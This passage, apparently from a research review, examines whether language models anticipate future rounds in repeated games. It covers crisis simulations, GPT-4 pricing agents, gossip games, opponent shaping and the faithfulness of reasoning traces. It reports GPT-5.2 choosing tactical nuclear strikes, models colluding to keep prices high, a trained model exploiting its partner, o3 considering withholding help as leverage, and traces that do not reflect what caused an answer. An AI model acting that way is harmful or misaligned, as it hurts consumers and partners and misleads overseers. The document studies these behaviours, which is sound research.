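In one game with a 20-turn deadline, GPT-5.2 was mostly restrained for 18 turns. On turn 18, it announced a nuclear threat but carried out only a conventional operation. On turn 19, it chose a campaign of several tactical nuclear strikes. Gemini had predicted an all-out conventional attack, based on GPT-5.2's earlier restraint. The simulation gave any nuclear-level action a 5 to 15% chance of becoming more extreme than the player intended, and this accident rule turned GPT-5.2's choice into full nuclear war. Both of GPT-5.2's full nuclear wars happened this way. The most extreme actions it chose in those games scored 725 and 950.

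This looks like a large response to the horizon, but the deadlines came with different stories. Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the two, while arguing that each model's behaviour was consistent enough across scenarios to make the deadline the likelier cause. The peaks for GPT-5.2 in each scenario give some support to both explanations:

| Scenario | Deadline | GPT-5.2's peak score |
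|---|---|---|
| Test of an alliance | none | 125–250 |
| Shift in global power | none | 175–450 |
| Race for minerals | 15 turns | 450–725 |
| Military standoff | 12 turns | 850–950 |
| Survival of the regime | 20 turns | 725–1,000 |
| Fear of a first strike | 15 turns | 950–1,000 |

The race for minerals is the most useful comparison because its prompt described an economic contest with no threat to the nation's survival. GPT-5.2 still escalated there at least as far as it ever did without a deadline, but it went further in the other three scenarios, whose prompts were more alarming. Players read in the first-strike prompt that success required decisive nuclear action, and in the regime-survival prompt that they should consider all options. Instructions like these probably caused some of the escalation.

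Even the "open-ended" games had a known last turn, because they were capped at 40 turns. In the alliance scenario, GPT-5.2 played a copy of itself for all 40. One side slowly lost territory throughout, yet neither went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. If a known last turn were enough to trigger escalation, the losing side should have tried something more drastic. A short deadline, or a prompt that stressed what would happen when time ran out, seems to have mattered more than simply having a known last turn.

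There were 21 games in total, and GPT-5.2 played only two against other models in each deadline scenario, so one or two unusual games could change the averages considerably. Running the same scenario many times, with and without the sentence that sets the deadline, would show how much of GPT-5.2's change the deadline caused.

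## Expecting punishment, building reputation and influencing a partner

Besides anticipating how many rounds are left, a player may expect its partner to return a favour, answer a price cut with another, or tell others how the player behaved. Several experiments vary these expectations or try to measure them. They differ in how much help the model had. In some, it received little more than a goal, while in others software did the planning or the model had been trained in the skill.

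### Sending money in the hope of a return

The simplest comparison is between one round of a trust game and one round of a *dictator game*, which is the same except that the receiver can't return anything. A purely generous sender should give the same amount in both, so sending more money in the trust game suggests that the sender hopes to get some back.

In *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 play both games under a variety of invented personas. Out of $10, it sent an average of $6.90 in the trust game and $6.30 in the dictator game. People in an earlier experiment sent $6.00 and $3.60. The chance of a return therefore accounted for 40% of what people sent, but only about 9% of what GPT-4 sent. The difference between GPT-4's averages was borderline significant (p = 0.05, one-tailed), and the smaller Llama 2 13B showed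 no such difference.

GPT-4 may have expected something back, but it would have sent most of the money anyway. Newer models might send little in a dictator game, since Tewolde and colleagues found that recent models consistently defect in single-round dilemmas. Any extra money they sent in the trust game would then be easier to interpret.

### Two firms that let a model set their prices

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) studied a repeated game with more practical consequences. Two firms sell similar products, and each has a language model set its price. Customers buy one of the products or neither, and the cheaper product attracts more of them, but not all.

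With prices scaled so that each unit costs 1 to make, the single-period equilibrium price is 1.47, and each firm earns about 22.3 points per period. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge about 1.92 and earn 33.8 from each. But if both firms charge the monopoly price, either can raise its profit to about 41.2 by cutting its price to 1.66. This is a prisoner's dilemma, with T = 41.2, R = 33.8 and P = 22.3. If the other firm would respond to a cut by permanently charging the single-period price, keeping the price high pays when the continuation probability is at least (41.2−33.8)/(41.2−22.3), or about 0.39.

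The models were two copies of GPT-4, and each run lasted 300 periods. In every period, the prompt gave each copy its production cost, a price ceiling, its own sales and profits, and both firms' prices for up to the last 100 periods. It also included the plans and insights the copy had written in the previous period. The copies could communicate only through their prices. Their instructions didn't mention retaliation or price wars, or reveal that the competitor was also a language model.

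Fish and colleagues compared two versions of the instructions. Both made long-run profit the top priority and encouraged the model to explore different prices. The "profitability" prompt added that it should not do anything to undermine profits. The "undercutting" prompt suggested trying risky or aggressive options and pointed out that a firm usually sells more when it charges less than its competitor. (GPT-4 already knew this. When asked, it gave the right answer 20 times out of 20 under either prompt.)

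There were 21 runs with each prompt. Over the last 50 periods, prices were typically above 1.47 with both prompts. They averaged 1.69 with the undercutting prompt and were substantially higher with the profitability prompt, in some runs higher than a monopolist would charge. The high prices were probably not due to incompetence, since GPT-4 reliably found the most profitable price when it had no competitor. But high prices alone don't show that the models expected retaliation for cutting them.

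### How strongly the firms punished price cuts

To see how the firms responded to each other, Fish and colleagues estimated how each firm's price depended on both firms' previous prices:

price now = constant + a × own last price + b × competitor's last price

| Prompt | a (own last price) | b (competitor's last price) |
|---|---|---|
| Profitability | 0.484 | 0.103 |
| Undercutting | 0.280 | 0.022 |

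A positive b means that a firm tends to follow its competitor's price changes. Cutting its price after the competitor does resembles punishment, and raising it after the competitor does resembles a reward. A positive a makes these responses last for several periods. Both numbers are larger for the profitability prompt, which also produced the higher prices. Fish and colleagues conclude that the firms' behavior was consistent with a reward-and-punishment strategy.

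But the average punishment was too mild to deter anyone. Suppose a firm cuts its price from the monopoly level to 1.66 and keeps it there. A competitor that followed the first row of the table exactly would lower its own price by about 0.03 at first and 0.05 in the end. The first firm would then lose about 2 of the 7 points per period that it had gained. The competitor might react much more strongly to a large, deliberate cut, but the regression can't show this because it averages over the ordinary fluctuations in each run. It also describes only how the firms reacted to the past, and a firm could copy part of its competitor's last price change without expecting anything.

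### Inserting a fear of price wars

Fish and colleagues looked for evidence about expectations in the models' written plans. Of 88,419 sentences, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. About 60% of the 221 came from runs with the profitability prompt.

A model might write such sentences without acting on them, so Fish and colleagues tested whether the text affected prices. They reset each run to just before an early period, leaving the market record unchanged. They then replaced one firm's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, taken from a run with the profitability prompt, and had the model set its price again. They did this with three sentences, for both firms in all 42 runs, in each of periods 2 to 13, which produced 3,024 new prices to compare with the originals.

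The new prices were 0.039 higher on average, which is about 9% of the gap between the single-period equilibrium price and the monopoly price. The increase was 0.058 with the undercutting prompt and 0.020 with the profitability prompt. Fish and colleagues interpret the smaller effect as a sign that the profitability prompt had already inclined the model to avoid price wars, even when this didn't appear in its plans. The model may also have already been charging more with that prompt, leaving less room for an increase.

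This comes close to the ideal of changing only the expected future, because the model saw the same market record both times. But Fish and colleagues also erased the model's insights, in case they contradicted the new plan, and that alone could have changed the price. When they again erased the insights but inserted sentences about undercutting the competitor, prices *fell* by 0.038. The content of the inserted text therefore mattered, and the erasure is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

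The harder problem is that the inserted sentences gave advice as well as a prediction. One said to avoid drastic price drops because they risked a price war, and another said to avoid constant undercutting. The model may have charged more because it expected retaliation or because its notes said not to cut prices. An experimenter could separate these explanations by inserting only a prediction, such as "the competitor matches every price cut" or "the competitor ignores price cuts".

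The experiment shows that GPT-4's written plans influenced its prices. It doesn't show how much of the original markup came from fear of a price war, which the plans rarely mentioned. Fish and colleagues also leave open what in the model's training causes it to avoid price wars.

They also tried to make the future matter less with a third prompt, which added to the undercutting prompt an instruction that profit received sooner was always preferable to profit received later. The average price was 1.685, compared with 1.689 without this instruction. The similar prices are only weak evidence that the model was indifferent to the future, because the instruction gave no discount rate and mild impatience shouldn't make much difference. If a price cut would permanently return prices to the single-period level, keeping a price of 1.69 is worthwhile at any continuation probability above about 0.17.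 The plans also mentioned price wars more often than with the original prompt, perhaps because the instruction drew attention to the future.

In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the runs with the profitability prompt using GPT-5.2, set to reason at length. Its prices averaged 1.79, still well above the single-period level. The researchers did not report inserting sentences into its plans, so the evidence about its reasons for charging more is weaker than it is for GPT-4.

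### What lowers the prices

Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, ran the same market with DeepSeek-V3.1. Prices were again higher with the profitability prompt than with the undercutting prompt, but lower overall than GPT-4's. With the undercutting prompt, the average price was slightly below the single-period equilibrium.

DeepSeek's pattern of punishment was the reverse of GPT-4's, where higher prices had gone together with stronger responses to the competitor's last price. DeepSeek's response was 0.165 with the undercutting prompt and only 0.077 with the profitability prompt, which led to higher prices. Differences in punishment therefore can't be a general explanation for why the profitability prompt raises prices. Garra did not repeat the insertion experiment because of its cost.

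Garra then tested three remedies: a warning in the prompt that someone was monitoring the market, a penalty that grew with the size and persistence of overcharging, and an additional seller that set random prices. The table shows the results for the profitability prompt on an index where 0 is the single-period equilibrium price and 1 is the monopoly price.

| Remedy | Average price | Index |
|---|---|---|
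| None | 1.73 | 0.57 |
| Warning | 1.58 | 0.24 |
| Penalty | 1.51 | 0.08 |
| Random third seller | 1.33 | −0.37 |

(The third seller lowers the equilibrium price itself to about 1.38, and the index in the last row takes this into account.)

The penalty worked better than the warning, but its effect is weaker evidence of anticipation. The models had no information about the penalty except their lower profits, and Garra found no clear sign in their plans that they had recognised it. They could have learned to lower their prices from past profits alone.

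The warning left the real payoffs unchanged, so any effect must have come from its wording. The models may have expected consequences, or the mention of monitoring may have made them more careful without their expecting any. There were only seven runs for each prompt and remedy, and Garra describes the results as exploratory.

### Reputation among strangers

A player can also care about the future when it will never meet the same partner again, if others hear what it did. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a donation game. In each round, a donor can pay a cost c to give another player a larger benefit b. The two then swap roles and move to new partners, and no pair meets twice.

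If nobody else learns what the donor did, giving can't earn it anything later. In the version with gossip, the recipient publishes a message about the donor that everyone can read. Players can then refuse to help anyone with a record of defecting. Suppose they all do this, and a player values each round γ times as much as the one before. (This *discount factor* plays the same role as a continuation probability.) A donor that always gives can expect

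−c + γb − γ²c + γ³b − … = (γb − c)/(1 − γ²)

while a donor that defects gets nothing now and nothing later. Giving is worthwhile when γ is at least c/b.

Gossip doesn't sustain giving if the game has a known last round. The last donor has no reason to give, so backward induction leads to defection throughout. Self-interested players should therefore give only if both the game is open-ended and others will hear about it, though universal defection is still an equilibrium in that case.

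Zhu and colleagues tested eight models, each in groups of its own copies. The table shows how often the models gave when the games were open-ended, with γ = 0.99.

| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning on | 0% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| Kimi K2 | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3 235B | 0% | 69% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning off | 0% | 94% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
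| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |

Zhu and colleagues class the four models in the top half of the table as reasoning models. In games with a known length, these models mostly defected even with gossip, while some of the other four still often gave.

The result for DeepSeek with reasoning on is strong evidence of anticipation. It gave every time with gossip and never without it, so the prospect of gossip must have changed its choices even in the first round, when there were no past actions or messages to react to. The mere mention of gossip does not explain this well, since the reasoning models mostly defected when the same gossip came with a known last round. They seem to have considered both who would find out and whether enough of the game remained for it to matter.

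As the formula predicts, cooperation also generally rose with the discount factor, especially among the reasoning models. Tewolde and colleagues found the opposite when players carried a record from partner to partner. The two studies used different games and models, so it isn't clear which difference explains the conflicting results.

In their prompts, Zhu and colleagues described each agent as self-interested, far-sighted and rational, and told it to maximise its total discounted reward. When gossip was allowed, they added that the recipient's message would be permanent and visible to all future agents, who might act on it. The models still had to work out that giving was worthwhile, but the prompts supplied the idea of reputation and the goal of valuing later rounds. Without these instructions, the same models might have given less weight to the future.

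Some of the behaviour was not forward-looking. When Zhu and colleagues added an agent that always defected, the others gradually stopped helping it as reports of its behaviour spread. A purely reactive rule, such as refusing anyone with bad reviews, would have the same effect.

### Predicting one move and planning many

Predicting a partner's next move is not enough to sustain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, shows more generally that if every player predicts the others' next moves and makes the best reply for that round alone, play eventually settles into an equilibrium of the single-round game, provided the predictions become accurate. In the prisoner's dilemma, that equilibrium is mutual defection, however likely another round is.

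By contrast, a player that plans ahead needs a theory of its partner's whole strategy, including how the partner would respond to moves it hasn't seen yet. In Kang's version, the player keeps a list of possible strategies and gives each a probability based on past play. Before acting, it draws one strategy at random according to these probabilities, then chooses the plan that earns the most against that strategy over the rest of the game.

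Acting on one random guess can be costly, but Kang shows that the cost is limited. With payoffs scaled from 0 to 1, the loss compared with the best possible plan is at most the chance that two separate draws would differ:

D = 1 − Σp²

where p is the probability of each strategy on the list. If the player is 90% sure of one strategy and gives another 10%, D is 0.18. At 99% and 1%, it is about 0.02. As the player learns which strategy its partner is using, the possible loss shrinks towards zero.

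Kang proves that players of this kind eventually come close to an equilibrium of the repeated game. The proof assumes that the partner's real strategy is on the list, that past play eventually rules out every strategy that would call for a different plan, and that players carry out the plans they choose. Cooperation is possible but not guaranteed, because constant defection is also an equilibrium of the repeated game.

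Kang tested the difference with Qwen 3.5-27B, an open model, in five games. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation was worth 3 points a round, mutual defection 0, and defecting while the partner cooperated 5. The prompt described a strategy of cooperating, punishing any defection for three rounds, and then cooperating again. During the 200 guaranteed rounds, cooperating for four rounds earns 12 points, while defecting once and then being punished for three rounds earns at most 5.

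Copies of Qwen played each other under three decision rules. Under the first, Qwen chose a move directly, with its reasoning switched off. Under the second, it predicted its partner's next move before choosing its own. Under the third, it had to identify its partner's strategy from a fixed list, and a program then simulated several plans against that strategy and picked the one that scored best.

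| Decision rule | In some equilibrium | On the cooperative path named in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Direct choice | 100% in four games, 0% in one | 0% in all five |
| Predict one move, then act | 100% in all five | 0% in all five |
| Identify strategy, then plan | 100% in all five | 99.5–100% |

These figures cover rounds 190 to 200 of 20 runs per game. All three rules came with the same description of the cooperative strategy and the same suggestion that the partner would probably follow it. In a harder version, Qwen had to learn the payoffs from noisy results. Play still followed the cooperative path 73–79% of the time under the planning rule, compared with 0–15% under the other two.

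The results fit the theory, but they provide little evidence about whether Qwen plans ahead by itself. The prompt named the cooperative strategy, the list limited what the partner could be doing, and the program compared the long-term payoffs. Qwen had to recognise the partner's strategy. None of the three rules let it reason freely about the whole game, so the experiment doesn't show whether it could have managed without the program.

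In the battle of the sexes, the cooperative outcomes are single-round equilibria, so a short-sighted player could follow them without giving anything up. The two simpler rules still scored 0%, although they always reached some equilibrium. Something other than short-sightedness must have caused this, such as difficulty settling on the particular pattern that the prompt named. The same difficulty may have lowered their scores in the other games.

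### Training a model to influence its partner

A player has another reason to think about the future when its partner learns from experience, because the player's current moves can change the partner's later strategy. Researchers call deliberately influencing a partner this way *opponent shaping*. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained a small model, Gemma 2 2B, to do it.

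Two copies of the model played each other in games of 20 rounds. One copy, the ordinary learner, was updated after every game to score better in games like the one it had just played. The other, the shaper, was updated only after every five games, based on its total score across them. A move that lost points in the first game could therefore raise the shaper's total if it made the learner easier to exploit in the fifth. The shaper's input also included a running count of how often each combination of moves had occurred.

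When two ordinary learners trained together on the prisoner's dilemma, both ended up defecting and earned 1 point each per round. When a shaper trained with an ordinary learner, the shaper earned 3.96 points per round and the learner earned 0.10. The shaper cooperated often early in training, then cut back sharply. It held its cooperation at a level that kept the learner cooperating, and finally reduced it further. By the end, the learner was cooperating with a partner that almost always defected, even though the learner would have earned more by defecting.

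Shaping can also benefit both sides. In the stag hunt, two players do best by hunting a stag together, but a player who hunts a hare is sure of a small reward. Pairs of ordinary learners settled on hares in 90% of runs and earned 1.30 points each on average. With a shaper, both players earned 3.96. In another version of the prisoner's dilemma, Garcia Segura and colleagues changed the shaper's payoffs so that mutual cooperation was its best outcome. The shaper then led the learner to cooperate, and the learner's earnings rose from 1 point per round to 2.86.

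A control model that was given a summary of the current game but trained in the ordinary way did not learn to shape its partner. The longer scoring period in training therefore seems to have been essential to this ability, as it was in Krueger and colleagues' control experiment.

The foresight may also have been only in the training process. The shaper could have learned a fixed set of responses to the running counts without ever predicting how its partner would change. Garcia Segura and colleagues tested only one small model in games with two moves, and did not vary what the shaper was told about its partner's future learning. Their results show that training can produce a model that exploits how others learn, but not whether that model anticipates anything when it chooses a move.

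## What a model's written reasoning shows

Many of the models in these experiments wrote a few sentences, called a *reasoning trace*, before choosing a move. The trace often mentions later rounds, but this does not show that they influenced the move, and they can influence it without being mentioned. The trace is better evidence when changing it, or changing the facts it cites, also changes the move.

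### How often players mentioned the end of the match

Payne and Alloui-Cros ran tournaments with different chances of ending and asked the models playing for a short reason before every move, collecting 31,949 reasons. They used two language models, a Gemini Flash model and Claude 3 Haiku, to label a random sample of 3,194. A reason counted as explicit about the horizon if it mentioned the remaining rounds or the chance of ending, and as implicit if it only alluded to them, with a phrase such as "in the long run". Their labels matched in 84% of cases.

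| Chance of ending after each round | Google's models mentioned the horizon | OpenAI's models mentioned the horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64.6% of 1,077 reasons | 58.3% of 652 |
| 25% | 55.0% of 218 | 42.6% of 129 |
| 75% | 98.6% of 148 | 30.0% of 10 |

The first two rows contain far more reasons than a tenth of the newer models' moves, so they must include the older Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The paper's overall rates, 94% for Google's models and 76% for OpenAI's, are higher than its breakdown by tournament allows. The exact percentages therefore deserve some caution.

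When the chance of ending was 75%, Gemini 2.5 Flash mentioned the horizon almost every time and almost never cooperated. At 25%, Google's models cooperated in 62.5% of the moves where they mentioned the horizon and 81.6% of those where they didn't. Thinking about a short game may have led them to defect, but the gap could also come from differences between the models. Gemini 1.5 Flash cooperated much less than its successor, so if it also mentioned the horizon more often, the gap would appear even if the mentions had no effect.

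The coders also recorded whether each reason included a theory about the opponent. Only 30% of Gemini's reasons did in the 75% tournament, compared with over 80% elsewhere. Payne and Alloui-Cros take this as a sign of strategic thinking, because an opponent's character matters less in a short match. A simpler explanation is that most moves in that tournament were opening moves, made before the opponent had done anything in the match.

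GPT-4o mini's rate in the 75% tournament is based on only ten reasons, three of which mentioned the horizon. With so few, the true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the apparent decline in OpenAI's column may be due to chance.

In one of those three, GPT-4o mini wrote that both sides had just cooperated, cited the 75% chance of ending, and chose to cooperate again because this "could foster trust". Defecting has a higher expected payoff at those odds, even if the partner never cooperates again, so the model cited the relevant number but made the wrong choice. It also cooperated in the seven cases where it didn't mention the horizon.

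Claude 3 Haiku cited the same probability to justify opposite moves. In a tournament where matches had a 10% chance of ending, it once defected against the random player because of the "high probability" that the match would end. It also cited the 10% figure as a reason to keep cooperating with the same kind of player after being exploited. Counting how often a model mentions the chance of a match ending therefore can't show whether it used that chance in a calculation or just repeated a phrase that could justify either move.

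### Mistakes that match the move

Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that the written reasons produce the moves, because each reason comes before its move and the content of the reasons varies with the moves. Neither point proves this. A reason written first may not influence the move, and the prompt could shape both the reason and the move.

The better evidence comes from the models' errors. In the 75% tournament, Gemini 2.5 Flash once wrote that the match should last four rounds on average, when the right answer was 1.33. It seems to have mistaken the chance of ending for the chance of continuing. It then cooperated, which it rarely did in that tournament. Cooperating would have been sensible in a four-round match against a partner playing tit for tat. In another match, an OpenAI model wrote that both sides had consistently cooperated, although its opponent had just defected. The model then cooperated.

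Both moves fit the mistaken text better than they fit the facts, as we would expect if the text guided them. But a model already inclined to cooperate may have written the text, errors included, to justify cooperating. An experimenter could test this by correcting the number in Gemini's stated reason and letting the model continue from there. Fish and colleagues did something similar with GPT-4. They inserted sentences about price wars into its plans, and it set higher prices.

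### Longer records and less cooperation

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, used models' written reasoning to explain why they cooperate less when they can see more past rounds. They had copies of seven open models play four games for up to 500 rounds: the prisoner's dilemma, the traveler's dilemma, a trust game and a three-player public goods game. They always told the models that there was a 99% chance of another round and that the goal was to maximise long-run points, and asked them to give reasons before choosing. They varied the number of past rounds shown in the prompt from none to 80.

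In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation fell as the visible record grew beyond the first few rounds. In the other ten it stayed high. Here are some of the cooperation rates, in percent:

| Model and game | 2 past rounds visible | 80 past rounds visible |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, trust game | 93 | 7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prisoner's dilemma | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 92 | 21 |
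| Llama 3.3 70B, trust game | 51 | 7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, public goods | 100 | 100 |
| Mistral 7B, trust game | 38 | 35 |

The size of the fall varied enormously. Mistral's 3-point dip in the trust game counts among the 18, alongside GPT-OSS-120B's drop of 85 points.

A longer record changes the history a model sees but not what it is told about the future, so these results show how models respond to the past. To connect the results with foresight, Liu and colleagues counted words in 378,000 traces. Their forward-looking list includes "future", "long-term", "reputation" and "mutual benefit", and their history-following list includes "risk", "betray", "punish" and "pattern". With 80 rounds visible, forward-looking words made up an average of 50.4% of the words counted from both lists in the ten combinations where cooperation held up, and 34.0% in the 18 where it fell.

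The lists partly measure cooperation itself. "Maintain cooperation" counts as forward-looking, so a player that only describes what it is doing raises its score. "Retaliate" counts as history-following, although fear of retaliation is one of the main reasons to care about later rounds. In one published trace, Llama 4 Scout kept its claim at the maximum in the traveler's dilemma because undercutting might make its partner retaliate and lower future payoffs. This is reasoning about the future, but the word "retaliate" lowers the ratio. The wording could also be a result of how the game has gone rather than a cause of the player's choices, since a long record of defections would produce both gloomier words and more defections.

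### Changing the record and removing the reasons

Two further experiments tell us more, because they changed something and watched the moves. In the trust game, Liu and colleagues kept 80 rounds visible but replaced all except the last two with invented records of mutual cooperation. The cooperation rates, in percent, were:

| Model | Real record | Mostly invented cooperative record |
|---|---|---|
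| Gemma 3 12B | 10 | 84 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3 | 36 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7 | 97 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2 | 88 |
| Mistral 7B | 35 | 45 |

The prompts were as long as before, so the content of the record caused most of the original decline, at least in the first four models. The recovery mostly disappeared once half the visible rounds were real, and Llama 4 Scout fell back to 12%. When a copy of Llama 4 Scout that saw two past rounds was paired with a copy that saw 80, the first cooperated in 32% of its choices and the second in 4%.

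These are strong responses to the past, but they don't rule out foresight, because a player that plans ahead has more reason to cooperate with someone who appears to have cooperated 78 times.

The other experiment asked for the move alone, without written reasoning. With 80 rounds visible, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated in every round of the trust game, compared with 7% of its choices when it wrote reasons. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's cooperation rate in the traveler's dilemma was 85%, compared with 8% with reasoning. Liu and colleagues chose these examples because they were each model's largest change. Across all 28 combinations, cooperation was higher without reasoning in 17, lower in four and the same in seven. Gemma's contributions to the public good fell from 53% with reasoning to zero without it.

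*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* reports a similar effect in a 50-round prisoner's dilemma. Llama 3 70B cooperated in every round when it gave only its move, but almost never when it reasoned step by step first.

Asking for written reasoning can change what a model does, but that doesn't show that the reasons it gives are the ones that matter. The move a model makes without reasoning isn't necessarily more trusting, either. When Gemma gave only its move in the public goods game, it contributed 79% of the time with a record of exactly three rounds and never at the other eight record lengths. No sensible strategy would produce that pattern, and a quirk of the prompt seems a more likely cause.

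### Training a model on forward-looking reasons

Liu and colleagues then tried to show that forward-looking reasoning causes cooperation by training a model to reason this way. They collected traces from six models playing the public goods game, discarded those without forward-looking keywords, and had Llama 3.3 70B grade 12,000 of the rest. They kept traces that scored highly for looking ahead, coherence and referring to specific past events, then removed near-duplicates, which left 1,843 traces. They used 1,751 of these to train Mistral 7B, whose cooperation had declined in all four games.

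With 80 past rounds visible, Mistral's cooperation rates changed as follows:

| Game | Before training | After training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods (used in training) | 50.3% | 99.9% | +49.6 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 85.3% | 100.0% | +14.7 |
| Trust game | 34.8% | 100.0% | +65.2 |
| Traveler's dilemma | 16.6% | 95.9% | +79.3 |

Liu and colleagues selected traces for their style of reasoning, regardless of the move, but 98% of the selected traces ended in a contribution. A model trained on them would learn to cooperate whether or not it learned to look ahead, and the researchers acknowledge that their selection doesn't fully rule this out.

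They reply that the training carried over to games the model hadn't trained on. The traveler's dilemma is the best evidence. In the training game the cooperative option was called A0, but in the traveler's dilemma A0 is the lowest claim and A3 the highest. The trained model mostly chose A3, so it had learned more than to write "A0". At some record lengths, though, between 12% and 25% of runs fell to low claims. The other two games are weaker evidence because the rules in the paper's appendix make A0 the cooperative option there too.

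I think the transfer defeats the simplest objection and leaves a better one standing.

A model could have learned to find and choose the option that is best for everyone in any game, without considering later rounds. Training on the selected traces would have taught it exactly that, since many of them contain arguments from mutual benefit.

An announced last round, like the one in *Coopshift*, would help separate the two explanations. A model that had learned foresight should cooperate less in that round, while one that had learned to seek the best joint outcome should keep cooperating. Liu and colleagues never changed the 99% chance, so their results can't distinguish the two. A partner that always defects would be another useful test, because the trained copies played only each other and rarely met a defection. A third test would be to train a second copy of Mistral on equally cooperative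 traces that never mention the future, and see whether it improves as much.

### Whether traces report the causes of answers

Researchers call a reasoning trace *faithful* if it reflects what led to the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes two routes from a prompt to an answer. Information can pass through the written reasoning, or the model can take its answer directly from the prompt and write reasoning that doesn't affect it. A faithful trace has to be enough to determine the answer, and the model has to use it. If a trace ends "so I will cooperate" and the model then cooperates, the trace may be enough to determine the answer even though the model didn't use it.

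Much of the evidence that reasoning traces can be unfaithful comes from experiments with hints. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) describes work by Turpin and colleagues in 2023 and Chen and colleagues in 2025, who put hints to the answer in their prompts and found that models often followed the hint without mentioning it. A model in a repeated game could likewise defect because the prompt contains the words "final round" but write only about its partner's behaviour. Traces that never mention the game's horizon are therefore weak evidence that a model ignores it.

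A model can also write out its reasoning after it has reached a decision. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) examined nine open models on seven reasoning benchmarks and found that the models had often settled on an answer before the trace reached it, then kept writing. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), researchers trained models on solutions swapped between unrelated grade-school maths problems. The models still correctly answered 82% of problems of familiar types but never wrote a valid solution. The researchers caution that the models may still have done useful reasoning internally.

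Traces may still be useful. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* also cites work from 2025 suggesting that they tend to be faithful when the model needs the written steps to get the answer. A model may not need them in a simple prisoner's dilemma, since Pal and colleagues' models chose their moves without any explanation. Working out the expected length of a match, or comparing payoffs over many rounds, is harder to do in one step. Gemini's miscalculation is therefore a more promising place to look for reasoning that affected the model's choice than a general remark about trust. However, most of these findings come from outside games, and earlier work reviewed in *Lie to Me* (2026) suggests that faithfulness varies with the model and the task.

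A model's written reasoning can help distinguish reluctance to cooperate from lack of skill. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) analysed 8,807 private thoughts that models wrote before acting in a task where they lost nothing by helping others. OpenAI's o3 wrote about withholding help or using it as leverage in 39.3% of its thoughts, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 never did. GPT-4.1 mini hardly ever wrote such things but, like o3, did badly, apparently because it lacked skill. The two failures might have looked the same from the results alone.

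*Position* (2026) describes a test that would suit repeated games well. The experimenter changes the factor described as decisive in the trace and checks whether the behaviour changes as the trace implies. For example, if a model writes that it is cooperating because another round is 99% likely, the experimenter lowers the probability to 1% and asks again with the same history. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) recommends that anyone who uses traces as evidence check whether they represent the model's internal decision process. Neither the tournament study nor *The Memory Curse* did so for individual traces.

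### Looking for the future inside the model

Researchers can also skip the text and examine a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes a prompt. They often use a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to extract specific information from the activations.

In *Time in the Residual Stream*, Gupta and Shenk (2026) used probes to study how seven open models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters represent lengths of time. They gave the models sentences that differed only in when something would happen, from one day to 500 years ahead. In every model, the activations shifted along a consistent direction roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the time, so going from one day to ten moved them about as far as going from ten days to a hundred.

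That shows the models had the information, but not that they used it. Gupta and Shenk report that the attention heads (components that carry information between words) that encoded the horizon most strongly were almost entirely different from the ones that causally controlled it. GPT-4o mini may also have had the information without using it when it cited the 75% chance and cooperated anyway, but researchers can't inspect its activations because OpenAI hasn't released the model's weights.

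Changing a model's activations gives stronger evidence than reading them. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) combined probes with such interventions and traced a model's preference for short-term or long-term options to its middle and upper layers. *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2026) found a similar direction in Qwen3-32B and used it to steer the model. The researchers note that long-term answers also tend to be more abstract and preventive. Steering a model along this direction might therefore change its style as well as its time horizon.

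There is some evidence of planning too. In a navigation task, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) used probes to recover rough plans that extended beyond the next step. After the model wrote its reasoning, the best probe identified the next action 66% of the time. Activations from before the reasoning held more information about the longer route than activations from after it. If the same happens in games, a model could have a plan for later rounds that its written reasoning about the present round never mentions.

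The closest work on repeated games, *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, identified a direction in Llama 3 8B that controls whether it cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma. The researchers could move the probability of cooperation from zero to 92.5% by fixing the direction's strength at one layer. But when they repeated the search on new prompts, they found a different direction that had little effect under the same test. The model's usual late swing towards cooperation also vanished when they gave the moves neutral names.

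The same method could test whether a model acts on expected future rounds. A researcher would give an open model the paired prompts from *Coopshift*, which show the same history with and without future rounds, and look for a direction in its activations that separates them. The researcher would then impose the "last round" direction while the model reads the prompt that makes another round likely. If the model defects, and random changes of the same size do not make it defect, its choice depends on its internal representation of the future. The experiment would need several wordings and neutral names for the moves, to rule out a direction tied only to the phrase "last round".

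## Strategy or imitation of training text

Suppose that experiment succeeded, and a model's move turned out to depend on its internal representation of the last round. The model might have worked out that nobody could punish it afterwards. Or it might have picked up from textbooks and online discussions that players defect in last rounds. A sceptic could argue for the more modest explanation like this:

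1. Language models learn from text that contains a great many repeated dilemmas.
2. In that text, long or open-ended games go with cooperation, and final rounds go with defection.
3. A model could reproduce those associations without weighing any consequences.
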